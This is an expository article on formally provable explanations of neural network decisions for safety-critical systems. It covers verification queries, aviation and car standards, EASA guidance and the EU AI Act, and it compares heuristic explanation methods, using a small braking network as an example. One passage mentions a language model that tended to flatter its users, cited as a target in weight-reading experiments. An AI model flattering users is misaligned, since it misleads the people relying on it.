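# Black-box neural networks in safety-critical systems and formally correct explanations of their decisions

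## Neural networks, opacity and proofs about a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A deep network computes in several successive layers. Engineers have trained deep networks to recognise road signs, help with medical diagnosis and warn aircraft of collisions, and the results often match or beat software written by hand. The networks are also black boxes, because a person can inspect the inputs, the outputs and every weight and still not understand why the network reached a particular decision. This is a common reason for keeping neural networks out of safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or do serious damage, such as flight controls, pacemakers and car brakes.

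Formally correct explanations are meant to answer that objection with a proof. Such an explanation is a statement about why a network decided as it did, proved to hold for every input in a stated domain. Usually the statement names some components of the input, and the proof shows that the decision stays the same as long as those components keep their values. Computer scientists have worked on these explanations since 2018, using tools from formal verification. In this branch of computer science, people prove that a chip or program meets its specification instead of only testing it on examples.

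### What a network computes

The input to a network is a list of numbers, and each entry in the list is a feature. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel or the reading of one sensor. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives each feature a domain, the set of values it may take, and defines the feature space as the set of all combinations of such values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. (Researchers who study the insides of networks use the same word for patterns among the neurons, which are a different thing.)

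Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function to the resulting sum z. The one that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged, and a negative sum becomes zero. Without this bend at zero, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, point out that activation functions allow networks to learn arbitrarily complex functions and, for the same reason, make it much harder to prove anything about the networks.

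In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. Their network turns the input (1, 1, 1) into the sums 7, 8 and 11. The ReLUs leave these sums unchanged because all three are positive. The last layer then combines them into the scores 15 and −4, so the decision is the first class.

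A still smaller network will serve as a running example. It is an invention for illustration, and no car runs it. Three sensors each report how strongly they detect an obstacle ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1: a radar (x1), a camera (x2) and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light (x3). The network has two neurons and a single score,

y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5

and the system brakes if y > 0. (This amounts to two classes, "brake" with score y and "do not brake" with score 0.) Suppose all three sensors report an obstacle at full strength, so that the input is (1, 1, 1). The first neuron gives ReLU(1) = 1. The second gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The score is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the car brakes. For the input (0.3, 1, 0), a faint radar return and a camera signal without any support from the lidar, the score is 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the car drives on.

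### Why the weights do not give the reasons

A reader can understand the braking network by eye. The radar counts directly, while the camera and the lidar count only when their readings add up to more than 1, which neither can reach alone. A network with a million weights has the same kinds of parts, each just as easy to inspect, but nobody can use them to summarize the whole network this way. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls manual reasoning about large networks impossible because their structure makes them incomprehensible to people. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that looking inside today's generative systems shows "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that it is not obvious how these carry out cognitive tasks.

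A company may refuse to show its network to outsiders, and publishing the network would solve that problem but not the opacity discussed here. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing how a particular run went on particular hardware and data. The owner of a neural network can know everything about the code and a given run, including every multiplication, and still not know how the algorithm works as a whole.

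The gap comes from how people make networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each rule for some reason, and people can usually ask the programmer about it. A network's weight has its value because that value, together with all the others, reduced the error on the training examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the question of why a finished network produces its outputs from the question of why training led to that network. Formal explanations address only the first question.

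Recent experiments with large language models cast some doubt on the claim that nobody can read weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks. The model named the game for each without running any of them. It did worse on language models, failing in all four attempts to identify from weights alone the one that tended to flatter its users. Size seems to matter even among small networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a result by Liu and Yang in which the same model, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably and networks of 3,457 weights less well.

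Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation between them. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes in one network, the model still worked out which outputs belonged together but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order in a well-known dataset. Most of these results come from single runs, and stronger models may well do better. Still, identifying the game a network plays falls far short of explaining why it made a particular move, and even further short of proving that explanation correct.

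### What a verifier can settle

It is possible to prove something about a network without understanding how it works, as long as the question is precise. The question verification researchers have studied most is whether small changes to the input can change the network's answer. Such changes can cause dangerous errors. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

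A network N is locally robust at an input x, for a perturbation radius ε, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in which each feature differs from its value in x by at most ε.

The radius is the largest change allowed in any one feature, though distance can be measured in other ways. Kwiatkowska and Zhang compare N(x′) with the correct label for x, so their definition requires the network to be right as well as stable. Researchers who study explanations compare N(x′) with the network's decision for x, even if it is wrong, because that is the decision they want to explain.

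A verification query checks a property of a network by searching for an input that violates it. Bassan and colleagues write the query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input, N is the network and Q is a condition on the output. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does. In a robustness proof, P describes the permitted inputs and Q describes a different decision. UNSAT therefore means that the network is robust on those inputs, and SAT means that it is not, though newcomers often confuse the two.

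For the braking network at (1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.2, P allows each sensor any value from 0.8 to 1, and Q is y ≤ 0. The first neuron gives at least 0.8 and the second at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so y is at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the car brakes on every one of these infinitely many inputs. With ε = 0.5 the query is SAT, because at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 and the car does not brake. The network is robust at (1, 1, 1) exactly when ε is below 0.5.

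A verifier is a program that settles queries like these, mostly by bounding and splitting. From the ranges of the inputs it computes, layer by layer, a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. Over the whole domain of the braking network, the sum entering the first neuron lies between 0 and 1, so its ReLU always leaves the sum unchanged. The sum entering the second lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU could be in either state. If the bounds on the output rule out the unwanted result, the proof is finished. Often the bounds are too loose to do this. In an example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the method replaces the bend of each ReLU with straight lines and gives an upper bound of 7 for a neuron that no permitted input takes above 6. The verifier then picks a ReLU that could be in either state and splits the problem into two cases according to its input z, one with z ≥ 0, where ReLU(z)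 = z, and one with z ≤ 0, where ReLU(z) = 0. Splitting the second neuron of the braking network gives y = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 in the first case and y = x1 − 0.5 in the second, both linear. In a larger network, each case has one fewer bend and tighter bounds, and the verifier repeats the procedure until it has ruled out every case or found a violating input.

Verification is computationally hard in general. Splitting each ReLU into an active and an inactive case suggests why, since a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of these states (*Learning to Split*, 2025).

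The usefulness of a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always settles the question given enough time. A verifier that computes bounds and never splits can be sound but incomplete, because it has to report "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. Testing on random inputs is not a sound way to certify a property, because it can miss the inputs where the property fails. In the braking network with ε = 0.5, the car fails to brake at exactly one point of the permitted cube, the corner (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a billion random inputs from that cube would almost certainly miss it.

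A verifier that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of a programming error. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy. The Marabou verifier can produce a certificate with an UNSAT answer, and a separate program then checks the certificate case by case. At the time, this worked with only some of Marabou's features.

### Where formal explanations came from

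Marques-Silva dates the field to 2018 and 2019 and traces it to two papers. The earlier one, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), deals with Bayesian network classifiers rather than neural networks. These classifiers compute the probability of a class from observed features and give a positive answer if it passes a threshold. The method converts each classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and reads explanations off the diagram. In one example, a classifier decides on university admissions. An applicant has work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam, and is applying for the first time. The explanation for admitting this applicant consists of the work experience and the grades, because with those two the classifier would admit even someone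 who had failed the exam and applied before. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the conversion applies to only one family of classifiers.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) encoded the model as a set of constraints instead of a diagram and used a general-purpose solver to answer queries about it. An explanation is sufficient if its features guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. The solver can check this with one query, which fixes those features at their actual values, lets the others vary, and searches for an input with a different decision. If the solver returns UNSAT, no such input exists and the explanation is sufficient. The method works for any model that can be written as constraints, and they demonstrated it on tiny neural networks with one hidden layer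 of 10 to 20 neurons.

By then Katz and colleagues had published Reluplex (2017), a verifier for larger networks. It extended a standard algorithm for linear problems to handle ReLUs directly. Reluplex lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLUs, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues ran it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Ignatiev and colleagues did not use Reluplex because their procedure needed a solver in which they could add and remove constraints on the fly. They expected that dedicated verifiers could replace the solver and allow the procedure to handle larger networks.

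Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. Wu and colleagues list several projects that use Marabou to help compute provable explanations for networks that classify images, process text or steer robots.

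## Why an unexplained decision is a problem in a safety-critical system

A provably correct explanation is worth its cost only if somebody needs it. The usual argument that safety-critical systems need explanations bundles several claims, which are easier to test one at a time:

1. People may use a safety-critical system only if they have justified confidence in how it will behave.
2. For ordinary software, this confidence comes from tracing requirements to code, reviewing the code, and measuring how much of its structure the tests have exercised.
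3. A trained network has no such trace, and no set of tests can cover its inputs.
4. So the decisions of a trained network lack justification.
5. An explanation of the right kind would supply some of the missing justification.

Premise 4 follows from the others only if the kind of evidence that networks lack is the only kind that counts. Many critics dispute this assumption and point to test results, direct proofs of safety, or runtime monitors. Others agree that something is missing but doubt that an explanation would provide it.

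### How engineers come to trust ordinary software

Almost everyone agrees that safety-critical systems require justified confidence, but how much they require varies. In aviation, European and American authorities set numerical limits according to the severity of a failure. A catastrophic failure, which could destroy a large aircraft, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For a hazardous failure, which might kill or badly injure a few people on board, the limit is once in ten million hours. For a major failure, which mostly adds to the crew's workload and reduces safety margins, the limit is once in 100,000 hours.

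Testing alone cannot establish the strictest of these figures. A system that fails at a rate of p per hour has a probability of about e^(−pn) of running for n hours without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, engineers need that probability to be at most 0.05, which takes

n ≥ 3/p

failure-free hours. For p = 10⁻⁹ this comes to three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Authorities therefore judge software largely by how people built and checked it.

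The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. It sorts software into five levels by the worst harm a fault could cause: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety). At levels A to C, developers write requirements for the program, refine them until they are detailed enough to code from, and record the links between requirements and code in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise.

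At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out true at least once and false at least once. At level A testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. If a programmer had written the braking system from the previous section by hand, as the rule "brake if the radar reports an obstacle, or if the camera and the lidar both do", four tests would meet the level A criterion. When only the lidar reports an obstacle, the car drives on. Adding the radar makes it brake, and so does adding the camera instead. When only the camera reports an obstacle, the car drives on, and comparing this with the test where the camera and lidar both report one shows that the lidar can change the outcome too.

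These measurements help find code that no requirement accounts for. If every test passes but some line never ran, either a test is missing or the line does something nobody asked for. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. For grade D, the strictest, it highly recommends the same criterion that DO-178C sets for level A.

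All of this is evidence that people knew what the program was for, and that each part of it is there for a reason someone else can check. It does not prove the program correct or measure its failure rate.

### What a trained network lacks

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, set out to establish how and why existing aviation standards cannot be relied on for AI. The committee responsible, which SAE runs jointly with EUROCAE, is now drafting its own standard. Its slides for a meeting with the American aviation authority, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), name two gaps. People cannot directly understand a learned model's complex design, and they cannot directly trace its machine-produced low-level design to what the system is supposed to do.

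Structural coverage can still be measured on a neural network's code, but it is so easy to achieve that it provides very little assurance. The code of the braking network computes two sums, replaces negative values with zero, and compares the score with zero. The input (1, 1, 1) makes both sums positive and the car brakes. The input (0, 0, 0) makes neither positive and the car drives on. These two tests execute every statement and take both branches of every decision, so they satisfy even the level A criterion. They don't show how the network handles (0.3, 1, 0), the faint radar return with a strong camera signal. A far larger network has the same problem, because its code runs the same few lines for every neuron and its behaviour depends on the weights.

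Researchers have tried to measure test coverage by counting neurons, for example those that a set of tests activates. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, object that a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning. A high count may therefore be unrelated to the property the testers care about. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, can take about 10^1888 different values. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can specify exactly which ones are not noise.

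One might answer that engineers can still trace requirements, but now to the training data. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built much of its guidance on a similar idea. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, introduces "learning assurance", under which applicants are to show that their data are complete and representative, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on data not used in training.

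This evidence is useful to a regulator, but it concerns what the network learned from, and two networks with the same training data can still behave differently on an input outside that data. EASA itself concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of complex models, particularly neural networks, transparent enough. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the behaviour of learned systems as hard to capture fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. Premise 3 therefore seems well supported.

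### Whether good test results are enough

The best-known objection to premise 4 comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London also thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and check it. On this view, a network whose accuracy on a particular task is well tested meets the usual standard of justification in medicine.

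How far this goes depends on what tests can measure. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network N as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. Here f(x) is the correct answer, O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Testers estimate it from a sample, so they need a sample that is large enough and that resembles operation.

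Drug trials usually have large enough samples. The formula n ≥ 3/p applies to patients as well as hours, so if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a given side effect, we can be 95% confident that it affects at most one patient in 1,000. Samples of similar size are also informative for a network that reads X-rays, because radiologists have error rates of several per cent. Road deaths are much rarer, and in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and by then the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times.

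The test images also have to resemble the conditions in which the network will operate, which is harder to check. Suppose a network misreads half of all road signs in heavy snow, and heavy snow appears in 0.1% of the test images. Those images add only 0.05 percentage points to the measured error. On a road where it snows heavily a fifth of the time, the same network misreads at least a tenth of the signs.

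Sometimes test data contain the same misleading pattern that a network learned in training, so testing doesn't reveal the mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes such a case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, which used rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern held in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Sending them home because of that rule could have killed them. The researchers decided against using the network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and they had no way to check. More test data from the same hospitals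 would have made such an error look correct. A trial in which the network decided who went home would have exposed the error, but by harming patients.

The committee behind the new aviation standard has nevertheless taken a position fairly close to London's. SAE International & EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and treat safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. But their draft covers only models that have finished learning before they enter service, and on aircraft it goes no higher than level C. EASA has set the same limit for networks trained on labelled examples, because methods for meeting some of its hardest objectives do not exist yet.

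The committee says it set its limit out of caution about a new technology, but the limit is also consistent with how much testing is feasible. To support a rate of one major failure in 100,000 hours, engineers need 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying without pause would log in about four months. The same fleet would need 34 years for a hazardous failure and about 3,400 years for a catastrophic one. London's objection therefore holds only for systems whose tolerable error rate is high enough to measure, which excludes the flight controls and brakes that people usually have in mind when they call a system safety-critical.

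### Direct proofs and runtime monitors

If tests cannot justify confidence at these levels, a proof might, and the proof need not be an explanation. For example, the braking network might be required to brake whenever the radar reading exceeds 0.5. For any such reading, the first neuron contributes more than 0.5 and the second at least 0, so the score is positive and the car brakes. This argument covers every such input, whereas an explanation starts from one decision. Katz and colleagues gave this kind of direct proof for the collision-avoidance networks. Other methods, described by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, come close to explaining a decision because they start from it and work backwards to a set of inputs that provably lead to it.

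If engineers can state a safety property and a verifier can decide whether it holds, a direct proof is better than many explanations. The difficulty is stating the property. "Brake if the radar reads above 0.5" is easy to write down because a radar reading has a clear meaning. Nobody can write a condition on pixels that holds for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, and such a condition would itself detect pedestrians, leaving little need for a network. Researchers often prove local robustness instead because it doesn't require defining a pedestrian, but a network can be locally robust around an image it has misclassified.

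Bensalem and colleagues also find that methods for verifying robustness scale poorly, handling either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing features. They conclude that existing work cannot deliver provable guarantees and propose working towards statistical ones, first by analysing and testing the whole system, then by examining its AI components in detail. Statistical guarantees are a reasonable fallback, but the strictest targets would again require more failure-free hours than are available.

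A verifier can produce a sufficient explanation without the missing specification, in this case a definition of a pedestrian. It starts from the decision the network made and proves which features guarantee it. A person then judges whether the decision should rest on those features. That person only has to recognise a pedestrian, which people do easily, but the judgement is informal and can be wrong.

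Another approach is to leave the network unproved and add a monitor, a simpler program that checks the network as it runs and overrides it when necessary. For example, an engineer could add a separate rule that makes the car brake whenever the radar reading exceeds 0.5, and the requirement would then hold whatever the network did. In a related design, the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over whenever the complex one is about to take the system out of a safe region. EASA's guidance also calls for systems that can check whether their inputs stay within the conditions they were designed for, their outputs stay within set bounds, and their confidence is high enough.

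Monitors work well when a simple rule can recognise danger and the system has a safe fallback. Braking is usually safe, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash. To prevent that, the monitor would have to detect that the road is clear, which is the task the network was meant to do. Checking the range of the inputs also doesn't catch an ordinary input that the network misreads. The photograph in which one green pixel made the network classify a red light as green would pass any such check. For perception, then, both direct proofs and monitors leave much of the network's behaviour without justification, and premise 4 still holds there in a weaker form.

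### Approval, operation and investigation

An authority needs justification to decide whether to approve a system before anyone uses it, an operator to decide whether to follow its advice, and an investigator to find out what went wrong after an accident. EASA groups certifiers and investigators with developers, since all of them want to know in detail how the system works inside, and treats pilots and controllers separately. But certifiers and investigators need very different explanations, because a certifier has to consider every decision the system will ever make, and an investigator only one it has already made.

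Explanations of single decisions are weak evidence for approval, because good reasons for a thousand decisions prove nothing about the next one. At the approval stage, EASA wants explanations to clarify the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. Structural coverage serves much the same purpose as this last aim for ordinary code. Explanations can do part of this work, since one bad reason is enough to expose a fault, but they cannot show that no fault exists. EASA also regards explainability as impractical without confidence in the system's performance, so it treats explanations only as a supplement to performance evidence.

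According to EASA, a system that only improves the display of nearby traffic needs no explanations beyond existing practice, but one that recommends a diversion airport does, because the pilot must decide whether to accept the advice. The explanation must be relevant, valid and timely, and because the pilot has little time, it must be easy to understand while flying. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one attempt at this, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. The company says the system should let the crew trace its reasoning and leave the decision to the pilot.

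A proof that takes an hour is too slow to help a pilot in flight, and no explanation will help a driver in the second before a collision. Explanations can also make an operator trust a system too much. EASA lists both too much and too little trust among the risks of AI. The most automated systems may have no operator at all. The next version of EASA's concept paper, which opened for comment in June (EASA, 2026), covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. When there is no user, nobody can read an explanation during the flight, but certifiers and investigators still need one.

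Formal explanations are best suited to investigations, because investigators are asking about one known decision and can wait for an answer. They also need the exact input. EASA's guidance calls for recordings from which investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, held on an aircraft in memory that survives a crash. If the network's weights did not change in service, investigators can also examine the same network that made the decision.

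Suppose the car with the braking network hits an obstacle after receiving the input (0.3, 1, 0). With the radar at 0.3 and the lidar at 0, the second neuron gives 0 for every possible camera reading and the score stays at −0.2, so no camera reading could have made the car brake. An investigator might otherwise have suspected the camera's software first, because the camera reported the obstacle at full strength, but now knows to examine the lidar, the radar and the design that let their readings override the camera's.

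### Which rules require explanations

DO-178C and ISO 26262 require evidence about how people developed and tested the software, but not explanations of individual decisions. The draft ARP6983/ED-324 similarly relies on evidence of performance. It excludes human factors, which cover most of what a pilot would want from an explanation. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but the web page of the committee's European half, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 to AI and calls for an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI system is safe enough. An explanation could be part of that evidence, but a manufacturer can make the case without explaining individual decisions.

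EASA goes further in Issue 2 of its concept paper, which defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. The paper then sets out nine objectives for developers, certifiers and investigators. Only the first three appear to be about explanations themselves. Under these, applicants should identify who needs explanations, describe what those people need, and document methods that meet the need. The other six deal with confidence estimates, monitoring and recording. The agency's example methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the network, and simple approximations of the network around one input. None of them comes with a proof that its explanations are correct, although the agency presents the list as illustrative and expects it to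 change.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules have not yet been issued. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements they address. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that the agency had not published its responses by September, and a second proposal still has to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

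EASA explains in its summary that the proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act. Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must include information relevant to explaining the output in the instructions "where applicable", which gives them considerable discretion. The article is meant to help organisations operate these systems, and it does not require anyone to prove that an explanation is correct. It does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, and the Act's requirements are to be introduced through the rules for those sectors.

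Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. A person harmed by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and road traffic, and systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could not use Article 86 to find out why the car did not brake.

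An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. For now, manufacturers of safety-critical systems have little legal reason to explain individual decisions and none to prove that their explanations are correct, so the case for doing so has to rest on how useful the explanations are.

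### What an explanation can add

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan doubts that explanations of algorithms' decisions are of much use. She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technique makes an algorithm interpretable. She adds that people tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as confidence that the output is right or that the system does not discriminate, and that they can pursue those aims directly, for instance by checking the system's record. If the aim is reliability, she considers explanation at best a poor proxy. Durán and Formanek had defended a similar view of computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They hold that people can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque simulation if a reliable process produced them, and that people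 can judge the reliability of the process from validation, robustness checks, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

The complaint about vagueness is weaker against sufficient explanations, because they are defined exactly and a verifier can check whether an explanation meets the definition. A set of features that guarantees a decision may often not be what people mean by an explanation, but the investigator of the braking accident could still use it.

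Krishnan is largely right about reliability. The explanation of the car's failure to brake was correct, but the decision was terrible. Even a network that is wrong half the time has correct explanations for all its mistakes, so correct explanations alone don't show that a network is reliable. They can, however, reveal faults that the test data hide. In the pneumonia study, people found the problem because they could read a rule about asthma and knew enough medicine to distrust it. Krishnan could reply that a careful audit of the hospital data might also have found it, but the auditors would first have had to think of asthma, which the researchers could see in the rule. This supports premise 5 as long as "some of the missing justification" means help in finding faults and investigating failures. It would not support approving a system because its explanations look sensible.

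Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes the opposite objection, that explanations do not give enough transparency. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which inputs those are. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one example, a few rules about age and criminal record predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

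This is good advice for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, and anyone who proposes a neural network for such a task should have to show that a readable model does worse. The advice is harder to follow with camera images. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but a deep network still computes the similarity. In other designs, such as neural additive models, people can read how the features combine, but each part still contains a small network.

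Readable models do not remove the need for proofs either. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) that the path a decision tree follows to its answer can contain many more conditions than the answer depends on. A person who reads the path as the reason will then mistake irrelevant conditions for relevant ones.

Rudin's dilemma between copying the network and misdescribing it also leaves out explanations that cover only some inputs but are proved correct for all of those. "If the radar reads 1, the car brakes" is much simpler than the braking network, and it is true of every input it covers. It does not cover weaker radar readings, so it cannot misdescribe what the network does there. Rudin's objection applies fully to explanations that approximate a network or estimate which features influenced its decision, including the examples on EASA's list.

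## Why widely used explanation methods give no guarantee

The methods EASA lists as examples produce heuristic explanations, computed from gradients, random samples or a simplified copy of the network, without a proof that they are correct. Among the best-known methods, gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP give every feature an importance score, while Anchors selects a set of features, as a sufficient explanation does.

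### How the methods work

Gradient saliency measures how fast the network's score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. This rate is the derivative of the score with respect to that feature, and the derivatives for all the features form the gradient, which a single backward pass through the network can compute. On an image, the program colours each pixel by the size of its derivative. The resulting map shows only how sensitive the score is to tiny changes at that exact input, but users take the bright pixels to be the ones that influenced the decision.

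LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the network on each. For an image, it makes the copies by dividing the picture into segments and blanking some of them out. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as importance scores. Its inventors claim only that the linear model approximates the network near that input.

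SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. For any set S of features, v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. With m features in total, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

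where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. One can get the same number by revealing the features one at a time, noting how far the average output moves when feature i's turn comes, and averaging that movement over every possible order. Exact scores take too long to compute for most models, so the SHAP software estimates them.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions, and supporters of such scores have made strong claims on that basis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) quotes an earlier paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that the scores would reflect any effect the features might have on a classifier's output.

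Anchors, a method that the inventors of LIME published in 2018, looks for a small set of features that preserves the decision when the others change. It fixes the features in a candidate set, draws the rest at random, and accepts the set if the decision stays the same often enough, for instance in 95% of the draws. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) quotes the inventors' definition of an anchor, which says that changes to the remaining features "do not matter". A 95% share in a sample does not prove this, so an anchor is not guaranteed to be a sufficient explanation.

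### The braking network at (1, 1, 1)

When all three sensors of the braking network report an obstacle at full strength, the radar reading alone is enough to guarantee braking, whatever the other two sensors read. The camera and lidar readings also guarantee it, but only together. With the camera at 1 and the others at 0, for example, the score is −0.5 and the car drives on.

The gradient at this input is 1 for every sensor, so a saliency map would show three equally important sensors. LIME would also rate them equally if its copies stay within 0.3 of the input. In that range the second neuron never switches off, so the network is exactly y = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5. LIME would recover this formula without error, and its three coefficients are equal.

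The car also brakes everywhere in that range, because the network is robust at this input for any radius below 0.5. Anchors would therefore get the same decision in every sample without fixing any feature, and even an empty explanation would look sufficient. It is sufficient for changes of up to 0.3, and a verifier could prove this. Applying the result to larger changes would be a mistake, but an easy one to make if the explanation lists features without stating the range.

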